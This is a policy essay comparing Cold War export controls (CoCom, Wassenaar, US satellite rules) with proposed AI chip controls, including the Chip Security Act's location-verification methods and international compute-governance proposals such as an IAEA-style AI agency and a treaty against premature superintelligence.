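During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a second committee, ChinCom, with a stricter list for China than for the Soviet Union. The difference became known as the China differential. It widened in 1954, when the members shortened the Soviet list from 265 items to 170 and left the extra controls on China in place.

The allies increasingly used exceptions to the China list before they abandoned it. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, counted exceptions for China worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) put China's recorded imports from member countries in 1956 at $202 million, so that year's exceptions were equal to about 39% of that trade.

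In May 1957 the members spent three weeks looking for a compromise. The United States accepted one, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc from then on. He expected most of the other members to follow (Hansard, 1957).

Washington did little about it. Two weeks later, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, the British prime minister wrote that the disagreement had caused little trouble in Congress or the press. Eisenhower had already told reporters that he saw little advantage in the differential. The CIA estimated that China would save about $35 million a year, roughly 9% of its recorded imports from non-communist countries, if the allies relaxed their controls and the United States did not. The US kept its own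 total embargo until 1971.

Britain stayed in CoCom and kept controlling sales to the Soviet Union, but it stopped requesting approval to export goods on one list. The American veto could not prevent this small alliance shift because it could only block requests.

### What a thaw did to the controls

In the late 1960s the members created a second China differential to slow China's nuclear weapons tests, this time by withholding easier licensing for 42 items. President Nixon's opening to China soon undercut it. Using archives from several countries, Gong (2025) shows in *Computers for China* how the allies then competed for Chinese orders while using CoCom to agree on what they could sell. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

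One of those computers was the Cyber 172, which the French branch of an American company, Control Data, contracted to sell to China in 1974 for oil exploration. The deal, worth $6.7 million including software, needed approval from both Washington and CoCom. American officials wanted to be sure nobody would use the machine for weapons work, but China refused on-site inspection. They settled on a company technician who would stay for 18 months without unrestricted access to the computer. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979, five years after the contract.

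In 1979 German officials warned that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China better than the Soviet Union. Its members agreed to do so the following spring, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the committee survived for another 14 years. The controls on China lost much of their purpose as relations improved, but members still had a reason to keep CoCom because they feared the Soviet Union. Chip controls have no second target of that size, since Russia, Iran and North Korea together buy far fewer chips than China.

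### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's worst known leak happened while the veto was in full force. In two deals in the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines, which could cut smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the sellers misled licensing officials. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. The first four machines had nine, but Toshiba's subsidiary told the Japanese trade ministry they had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers and told its government they were for less capable machines.

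The deals came to light in the mid-1980s. By one account an employee of a Japanese trading company informed CoCom, and by another the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The cost of the damage to the US Navy is highly uncertain, with estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion.

CoCom had no power to punish violators. Japan banned the subsidiary from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* reports that both houses of the US Congress voted for sanctions on the companies. According to a 1987 US government paper in the CIA's files, Japan and Norway had lacked adequate penalties but had since strengthened their laws.

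The Toshiba case shows how much a shared control list depends on the national officials who review applications. CoCom had agreed on the right rule, but the Japanese ministry believed a false product description. Chip smugglers can mislabel servers in the same way, and a veto cannot stop sales that are never declared.

### After the Soviet Union

CoCom's purpose faded before the committee closed. In June 1990 its members agreed to a British proposal for a shorter "core list" and deleted 30 items at once, according to Hansard (1990). That year's cuts removed a third of the list, and govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) records a further cut of 50%. If both figures refer to the same kind of count, about a third of the original controls were left. Few wanted to drop the remaining controls. European officials told the US National Academies that they no longer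 expected a Soviet invasion but would keep some controls on very advanced technology.

The members then began to recruit the countries their controls had targeted. A British Foreign Office file, *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), describes a plan to relax the controls on reforming countries that set up their own export controls. In November 1993 the members agreed to disband CoCom, and it closed at the end of March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not start its controls until November 1996, which left a gap of 31 months.

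| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end | 28 founding states, later 42, including Russia |
| Target | Communist countries | No named country |
| Control lists | Members agree on them | Members agree on them |
| Licences | National officials issue them | National officials issue them |
| Sale of a listed item to a target | Any member can block it | Each government decides for itself |
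| Sale that another member has refused | Not allowed | Allowed, though the seller's government must report some sales |

The lists and the national licensing offices survived because governments had other uses for them, such as keeping weapons technology from Iraq and North Korea. Governments had no other use for the veto. In *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, a report for Congress, Grimmett (2006) finds that none of the countries negotiating the new arrangement seemed to want controls as strong as CoCom's, or as much American dominance.

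Chipmaking equipment was one of the first areas where the lack of a veto mattered. In May 1998 the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell a Chinese institute a machine for making specialised semiconductors. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO found that the United States was the only member that considered China's purchases of such equipment a cause for concern. Members shared no export information on 97% of the listed electronics.

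In 1986 the smallest features on Chinese chips measured 5 microns, compared with 1 micron on American ones. By about 2001 the figures were 0.18 and 0.13 microns. GAO estimates that China's lag shrank from seven to ten years to two years or less. The lost veto explains at most part of this change. The United States approved most of its own companies' applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China, and foreign firms, some of them American, had helped to build China's newest factories. A stricter American policy would still have achieved little while German and Japanese firms could fill the orders.

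The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, has never given members a veto over one another's exports. In 1999 the United States proposed a "no undercut" rule, which would have barred members from making a sale that another had refused. According to Grimmett, Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it. Admitting Russia looked sensible in the 1990s, but it gave Moscow a say over the control lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moscow held up updates to the lists, and the United States and several partners began adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment are also national decisions, so either government could drop its own without asking Washington.

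### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-built satellites. Chinese launches were cheap, and Chinese rockets carried more than twenty of these satellites in the 1990s. By the end of 1996 the Clinton administration had moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, which controls arms exports, to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods.

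In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after lift-off and killed people on the ground. Loral helped investigate the crash and passed findings to China without a licence. Rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so a House committee under Christopher Cox examined whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles, and concluded that they had. A law enacted in October 1998, before the committee reported, returned satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999.

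The change applied to sales to every country, so an American company now needed an arms licence to sell a satellite even to Canada or France, and often needed one to discuss the design with a foreign customer. A foreign satellite with a single American part on the munitions list needed US permission before it could go to another country. The US government would refuse permission for a launch in China, which was under a US arms embargo.

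The United States enforced its controls effectively at home. Loral built the ChinaSat 8 satellite for a Chinese customer but never got permission to ship it. It stayed in storage until another company bought it and launched it on a European rocket in 2008.

### How much business did the controls cost?

American satellite makers lost much of their market share after 1999. Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that their average share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% before 1999 to 50% afterward. Dutch Ruppersberger, a congressman who wanted looser rules, said the American share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

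Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the controls from other changes at the time. The telecoms boom ended in 2000 and satellite orders collapsed, so a few contracts could change market shares substantially. European manufacturers had also been improving for years and would have won some of this business anyway. Loral's satellite division was again one of the world's leading builders by the end of the decade, although the rules had not changed.

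Estimates of the money lost differ just as much. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. In a later Commerce Department survey, space companies reported losing a total of $1 billion to $2 billion in sales to export controls over the four years from 2009 to 2012. Both figures come from an industry that wanted looser rules, and the survey's annual figure is at most a quarter of the association's. American companies clearly lost some orders because of the controls, but the controls probably don't account for most of the lost market share.

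### Satellites without American parts

The behaviour of foreign manufacturers is better evidence than the market shares. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without parts from the American munitions list and advertised them on that basis. China launched the first, Apstar 6, in 2005, six years after the rules changed. It launched others for Indonesia in 2009 and for the European operator Eutelsat in 2011. These customers could use cheap Chinese rockets because their satellites supposedly contained nothing that the US government could control.

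Thales's satellites contained electronic parts that the American company Aeroflex had sold without the arms licences the State Department said they needed. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty in 2013, and Thales ended the product line. A manufacturer that wants to remove American technology has to trace every component through several layers of suppliers, and one mistake can bring the product back under American law.

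In January 2013, Congress restored the president's power to reclassify satellites, and most commercial ones returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The ban on exporting them to China or launching them there remained.

The purpose of the controls was still to avoid helping Chinese missile engineers, which had never required an arms licence for a sale to Canada. Participation was the weak point, because no European government had agreed to the American rules, and without CoCom Washington could not veto a French sale. Enforcement worked on American companies and on foreign companies that used American parts. Reversing the 1998 law took more than 15 years, even though both the industry and the Obama administration wanted the change by the end, and the reversal could not make foreign customers return.

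### Are AI chips harder to replace?

Supporters of chip controls can object that satellites are a poor comparison because AI chips are much harder to replace. Europe already had a complete satellite industry in 1999 and only needed new suppliers for some components. A company that wanted to replace Nvidia would need a competitive chip design, a factory able to make it and years of software development. Outdated hardware is also a bigger problem in AI, where a developer with five-year-old chips is at a serious disadvantage. A communications satellite may work for 15 years, so a slightly outdated design matters little to its owner.

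This objection is largely right for finished chips, and it suggests that chip controls will damage their target more, and for longer, than the satellite controls did. It is less convincing for chipmaking equipment. The American parts in a Dutch or Japanese machine are in much the same position as the American parts in a French satellite. Under the foreign direct product rule, the manufacturer has a similar reason to find other suppliers, and it can replace one component at a time.

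A government may also accept a worse product for the sake of independence. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the effort delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking. Advanced chips are far harder to make than pipe, but Beijing has likewise rationed the H200 for the sake of independence.

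The two cases also suggest some changes to chip controls. If Congress tightens the rules by statute, it could set them to lapse unless renewed and exempt allies from the start. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also adopt a no-undercut rule, which Wassenaar never did. For example, if the Dutch government refused to license a machine for a Chinese factory, Japan would agree not to license an equivalent for the next three years. This would be weaker than CoCom's veto but easier to accept, because a government would lose a sale only if a partner had already refused the same one. It would still depend on the partners agreeing that China was a threat, which only the United States believed in 2002.

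## Checking where AI chips are

A licensing officer knows what an exporter says about a sale, as Japan's trade ministry did when it licensed Toshiba's milling machines. But the officer usually cannot tell where the goods are a year later. Location verification would provide that information.

Smugglers have exploited the gap. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a case in which federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to divert $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to Chinese buyers. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

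### Inspections, attestations and signals

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require checks on advanced data-centre chips that leave the United States. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, put forward a detailed version in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists three approaches:

- **Facility inspections:** auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
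- **Company attestations:** a company with US headquarters, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, periodically certifies that it can account for all its chips.
- **Location signals:** the chip answers a message from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

The department could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

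Auditors can establish the most through an inspection, because they can read serial numbers and see who runs the site. Inspections also require trained staff and the host country's consent. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" visits could be predictable, giving owners time to move evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

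Attestations cost little but depend on the company's honesty. They work much better for a large American cloud provider, which has a reputation and assets to lose, than for a reseller set up last year.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, compares ways of checking chips' locations on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommends using signals from a central system, with inspectors following up suspicious results. Signals become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, and CSET considers them more robust than inventory software or video inspections. CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

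### What a fast reply proves

The signal method relies on a digital signature. Each chip stores a secret number, its private key, and the verifier holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips already contain such keys, which customers use to confirm that a chip is genuine. A check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
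2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the public key.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance that the messages could have covered in that time.

The random number prevents anyone from recording an old reply and sending it again. The distance calculation needs only the speed of the signal:

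maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in empty space and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds:

- at light speed, 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- through fibre, 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The 1,500 km limit always holds because nothing travels faster than light. The 1,000 km figure assumes the messages went through fibre all the way, but part of the route could be a faster radio link. The real distance is usually much shorter than either figure because network equipment and signing take time. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a verifier can send many messages and use the fastest reply.

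Whether a limit of 1,500 km is enough to rule out China depends on where the server is. Suppose a licensed data centre is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the server is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, which is realistic only if the server is very close to the data centre. Several servers in different places can narrow down a chip's location further.

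A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's private key was within the calculated distance at that moment. If someone copied the key from the chip, another device could answer in its place. The reply does not show who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is computing. The result would be the same if a Chinese company were renting the chip in Malaysia, so the November 2026 rule on remote access needs other evidence.

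A missing reply proves even less, because the chip may be in China but may also be broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall. The H200s stored in Hong Kong, for example, could not reply because they have no power.

Suppose a million monitored chips are abroad and smugglers hold 20,000 of them, none of which reply. If 1% of the other 980,000 also fail to reply for innocent reasons, that adds 9,800 silent chips, and about two-thirds of all silent chips are smuggled. If 5% fail to reply, that adds 49,000, and the smuggled share drops to 29%, so inspectors would find an innocent explanation on most visits. The system's value therefore depends heavily on how reliably honest owners keep their chips connected.

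### The bill's route into the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips.

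Lawmakers then loosened the bill. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added a choice between inspections, attestations and signals and extended the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that its chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS.

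If the June text became law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. The Commerce Department would have up to two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Huizenga proposed adding the June text to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July while the Senate's stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates said this made chip legislation more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

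Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that his approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two bills on chip and equipment exports to the defence package. The Act was close to passage but not yet law on 4 December, as congressional leaders had not released the final package. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), one supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures a chance of up to 65% of passing.

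### What Nvidia said it could do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though never in writing (summarised in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

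Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's own products support his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. The software can track processors for US government audits.

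The association may still have a point, because software that helps a willing customer keep an inventory is much easier to build than a check that works against an owner who wants to evade it. CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. Those benefits are a good but limited reason to build it, and CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory.

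### The back-door dispute

Location verification for exported chips assumes that buyers still want American chips, accept monitoring, and trust whoever does it. China tested the last two assumptions in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions but published no evidence that the H20 had back doors.

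Nvidia denied the accusation and soon adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

Huizenga's text is weaker than that. It says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip works. It leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law intact and does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily. A Chinese buyer also had some reason to worry about what might come later. The House draft of July 2025, which shows edits to the original bill, contains a clause on studying ways "to modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. Huizenga's text no longer has that clause, but Foster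 plans a stricter bill for the new year under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. If Washington could refuse or withdraw that licence, the effect on the owner would be much the same as a kill switch.

The dispute is clear evidence that Beijing will not trust a monitor that answers only to an American company or government. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, which had been buying the H20 and wanted more. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage these purchases, since it was trying to build up domestic chipmakers. In January 2026 it cleared three large technology companies to buy H200s, according to a photo caption in the Washington Examiner, even though the Chip Security Act was still pending. Beijing seems to give less weight to its suspicion of American chips when it needs them.

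### Buyers in partner states

Buyers in Malaysia or Indonesia may see monitoring as a way to get more chips. Exports of advanced chips to both countries have needed licences since November 2026. The Act would require the Commerce Department to report on whether to relax export controls for countries where chips carry the new checks, but the department wouldn't have to relax them. A firm that accepted monitoring and still waited months for a licence could fairly complain.

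The Act could also favour American companies over local ones, as the November rule does. An American cloud company in Johor could attest that it has all its chips. A Malaysian competitor could do so only if the Commerce Department judged it reliable, and would otherwise have to accept inspections or signals. Another problem is that some countries restrict the data companies may send abroad. Huizenga's text requires the department to allow for such laws but leaves the details to later rules.

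The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location functions could also make the systems that use the chips less secure, including in allied countries. Any function that accepts messages from outside gives attackers something to probe. But a small program that only signs random numbers is much easier to secure than one that reports on the chip's workload or accepts commands.

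There is little direct evidence yet of how partner-state buyers will react. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement should provide some, because it applies to foreign customers who could buy elsewhere. If they accept it without much protest, the premise is sound for now. A shift in orders towards Huawei would be a sign that the premise is failing.

The Act allows for the possibility that American chips will be in less demand. Each year the Commerce Department would have to compare foreign chips with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other export powers could not deal with the volume of unmonitored foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The waiver is a sensible hedge, but it would end the monitoring just when more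 of the world's chips were outside it.

### A monitor that both sides can inspect

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, loses a customer if it reports one for smuggling. Using a third party would make the results more credible to Washington and perhaps to its partners. Beijing would have less reason to trust the results, because BIS, which certifies the operator, is part of the US Commerce Department.

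A US-China agreement on AI chips would need a different system, and no government operates one today.

| | System that reports to Washington or the vendor | System that both sides can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Catch smugglers | Check what each side has declared |
| Keys | The chip's designer controls them | Each side controls its own |
| Code | The designer writes and updates it | Both sides review it and approve updates |
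| Results | One side receives them | Both sides receive the same results |
| Chips covered | American chips abroad | American and Chinese chips, including those at home |

Control of the keys would have to change first. Whoever installs a private key at the factory could keep a copy and use it to forge replies, so neither China nor the United States would accept a key installed by the other as proof. One solution is for each chip to generate two private keys, one for each country, while technicians from both countries watch. Each government would record the public key that matches its private key. A reply would count only if it were signed with both private keys, so a forger would need to steal both. To confirm that a chip is in a particular building near Shanghai, the United States would also need its own server nearby, in a locked room that Chinese staff could inspect but not alter, and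 China would need the same arrangement to check chips in Virginia.

Engineers from both sides would also have to read the program that signs the replies, compile it separately and compare the resulting files. If the files were identical, they could check that the chips were running that exact file. Both governments would have to approve each update, because otherwise the next version could contain a kill switch. Reading code doesn't rule out a hidden circuit in the silicon, so engineers would also have to take apart a random sample of chips. Nvidia and Huawei would both dislike this, since it could reveal trade secrets and weaknesses attackers could exploit.

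Data access is harder to settle. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. But neither military would want to give its rival a complete map of its data centres, because the rival could use it to choose targets.

A sampling scheme could reveal less. Each government would list its chips and give the other a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that hides the entry but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Inspectors would then choose 100 entries at random and ask to see only those chips. If 5% of the entries were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.6% (0.95^100). Sampling would not catch chips that a government had left off its list, so inspectors would also need production figures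 from the chip factories.

The largest change is covering Chinese chips, and the Chip Security Act contains nothing to prepare for it. If China makes 390,000 H200-equivalents a year and lets in 200,000 H200s, a system limited to American chips would cover about a third of that supply. Huawei and other Chinese designers would have to build in compatible keys and let American engineers examine them. China would demand the same of the United States, where the Act exempts every chip. American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so Beijing would gain little from a system that ignored their data centres in the United States.

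### How each system would survive a reversal

Under renewed engagement, a system that reports only to Washington would lose most of its purpose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to stop smuggling to foreign adversaries, and smuggling to China would end once anyone could sell chips there legally. Russia, Iran and North Korea would remain, but they are small buyers. Customers might still participate, because software like Fleet Intelligence also helps them manage their equipment. Enforcement would be weaker, because violating the Act counts as violating export control law, which the government would be using less.

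The same thaw would make a jointly inspected system useful, because each government could use it to confirm the other's declarations without relying on goodwill. The system would still be slow to build. Chips without a second key could not take full part, so it would have to grow as owners replaced their hardware. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, chips made after the agreement would make up half of it after one year and three-quarters after two. Designers could shorten the wait by leaving room for a second key in the chips they make now, without committing anyone to use it.

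A breakdown of engagement would hurt the joint system most. Either government could block the messages and expel the other's staff in a day. Enforcement would then fail on both sides, though the sudden loss of messages would itself be a clear warning. If the system had no kill switch, both governments could keep using their chips, but neither could punish the other through it. A system that could switch off a violator's chips would be stronger in theory, but neither government seems likely to agree to it. Checks on American chips in Malaysia or Singapore would continue because they never depended on Beijing's consent.

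Both systems could recover from a pause better than one based on paper reports. A chip sold during the pause still has its key, so the verifier can contact it later if the designer kept recording public keys and the owner kept the software. The verifier would not know where the chip had been during the pause, but might still be able to count it at its current location. Congress could preserve this ability at little expense by requiring designers to keep registering keys even while the Commerce Department waived the checks.

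If alliances shifted, the United States would still have reason to check where chips are, but it could do so in fewer countries. A government that turned hostile could refuse inspectors and make it illegal for companies to respond to foreign servers. American firms in that country would then have to choose which law to break, as ASML would if the EU blocked American export rules. The system would hold up better if Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and other partners ran the servers jointly with the United States from the start. A partner that fell out with Washington could then keep running the checks on its own territory, and would have its own records to share if relations improved.

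## An international AI agency and a treaty on computing power

A chip-checking system that Washington and Beijing both trust needs an organisation to run it and rules that define what it checks. Two papers propose these in detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from states that the agency has not approved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty against building AI much smarter than humans. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects such AI to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods.

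Belfield would start with America's allies and thinks China would probably stay out. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and expect nearly all other countries to follow. A change in relations between the two powers would therefore affect the proposals very differently.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the United States, the EU, Britain and China were all developing rules for the largest AI training runs. Such rules usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Belfield would require developers to notify their government and allow independent tests for runs above 10^26 operations.

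The agency would develop shared safety standards, check that members follow them, and spread the benefits of AI through research and access to computing power. It would grow in five steps:

1. Government safety institutes test the new models of 2025.
2. The institutes share data and agree on common testing methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into shared standards at the AI summits, a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023.
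4. The agency starts checking compliance, first by comparing companies' published documents with their promises and later through remote checks on chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

Inspections come last because governments and companies resist them. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

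The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept these requirements. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy chips again. Members would first set up a registry of chips, and Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Random audits and location checks would follow, and members would start refusing chips to outsiders only in the final step.

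The threat works because chips become outdated within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. That should deter a country from becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven," where companies could train models without oversight.

Belfield doubts that China would join, because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He also admits that critics could call the agreement unfair. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, bought many chips but did not yet have effective rules for the most advanced AI, and could resent limits on their supply.

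The plan depends on three of the five premises: that the allies act together, that they keep control of the chip supply chain, and that governments keep their policies across elections. It needs inspections only in friendly countries at first. It also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that AI progress will continue to come largely from more computing power.

### What had changed by late 2026

| Belfield's starting point in 2024 | Situation in late 2026 | Effect on the plan |
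|---|---|---|
| A US executive order makes developers report their largest training runs | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | The agency has fewer American rules to build on |
| US controls keep advanced chips from China | Washington licenses H200 sales to China case by case | A state can get good chips without accepting inspection |
| Allied companies control chip production | They still lead in the best chips, but Chinese production is growing | A refusal to sell does less damage |
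| 10^26 operations marks the most advanced models | Developers need fewer operations for the same capability | The threshold has to fall |
| No registry tracks advanced chips | Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips | Part of the chip agreement could arrive early, as American law |

The first of Belfield's five steps happened in 2025, when the American and British institutes tested new models. The third suffered a setback that February, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's closing statement. In September 2026 Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

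The H200 decision damages the plan more. Belfield hoped the Secure Chips Agreement would give countries chips in exchange for accepting inspection and oversight of their AI developers. The United States instead allows H200 sales to China in return for a 25% fee, and its conditions do not limit how the buyer trains its models.

Beijing has also shown that access to chips may be a weak incentive. A government that leaves 600,000 licensed H200s in Hong Kong is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to buy more. The offer should still appeal to middle powers such as Malaysia, which want American chips and have no comparable chip industry to protect.

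The threshold has also become outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 two years later at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. This range is too wide for an agency to rely on lowering the threshold by a fixed amount each year, so it would have to keep testing models near the limit.

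These changes have put Belfield's steps out of order. He expected the agency and the chip agreement to develop side by side and then join. If the Chip Security Act passes, the United States could require location checks by the end of 2027, with no agency to decide which countries should get the chips. The United States might also fail the agency's first assessment, which would oblige members to stop selling chips to the country that designs most of them. The allies would now do better to share a chip registry and incident reports first, and to leave certification until Washington has rules that an agency could certify.

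### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is much stricter. It would stop most progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
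| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban would start well below the leading models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

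Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would need to declare anything, but the limit would affect companies immediately. The November 2026 American rule lets a data centre rent up to 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers without a licence, about 47 times the treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster.

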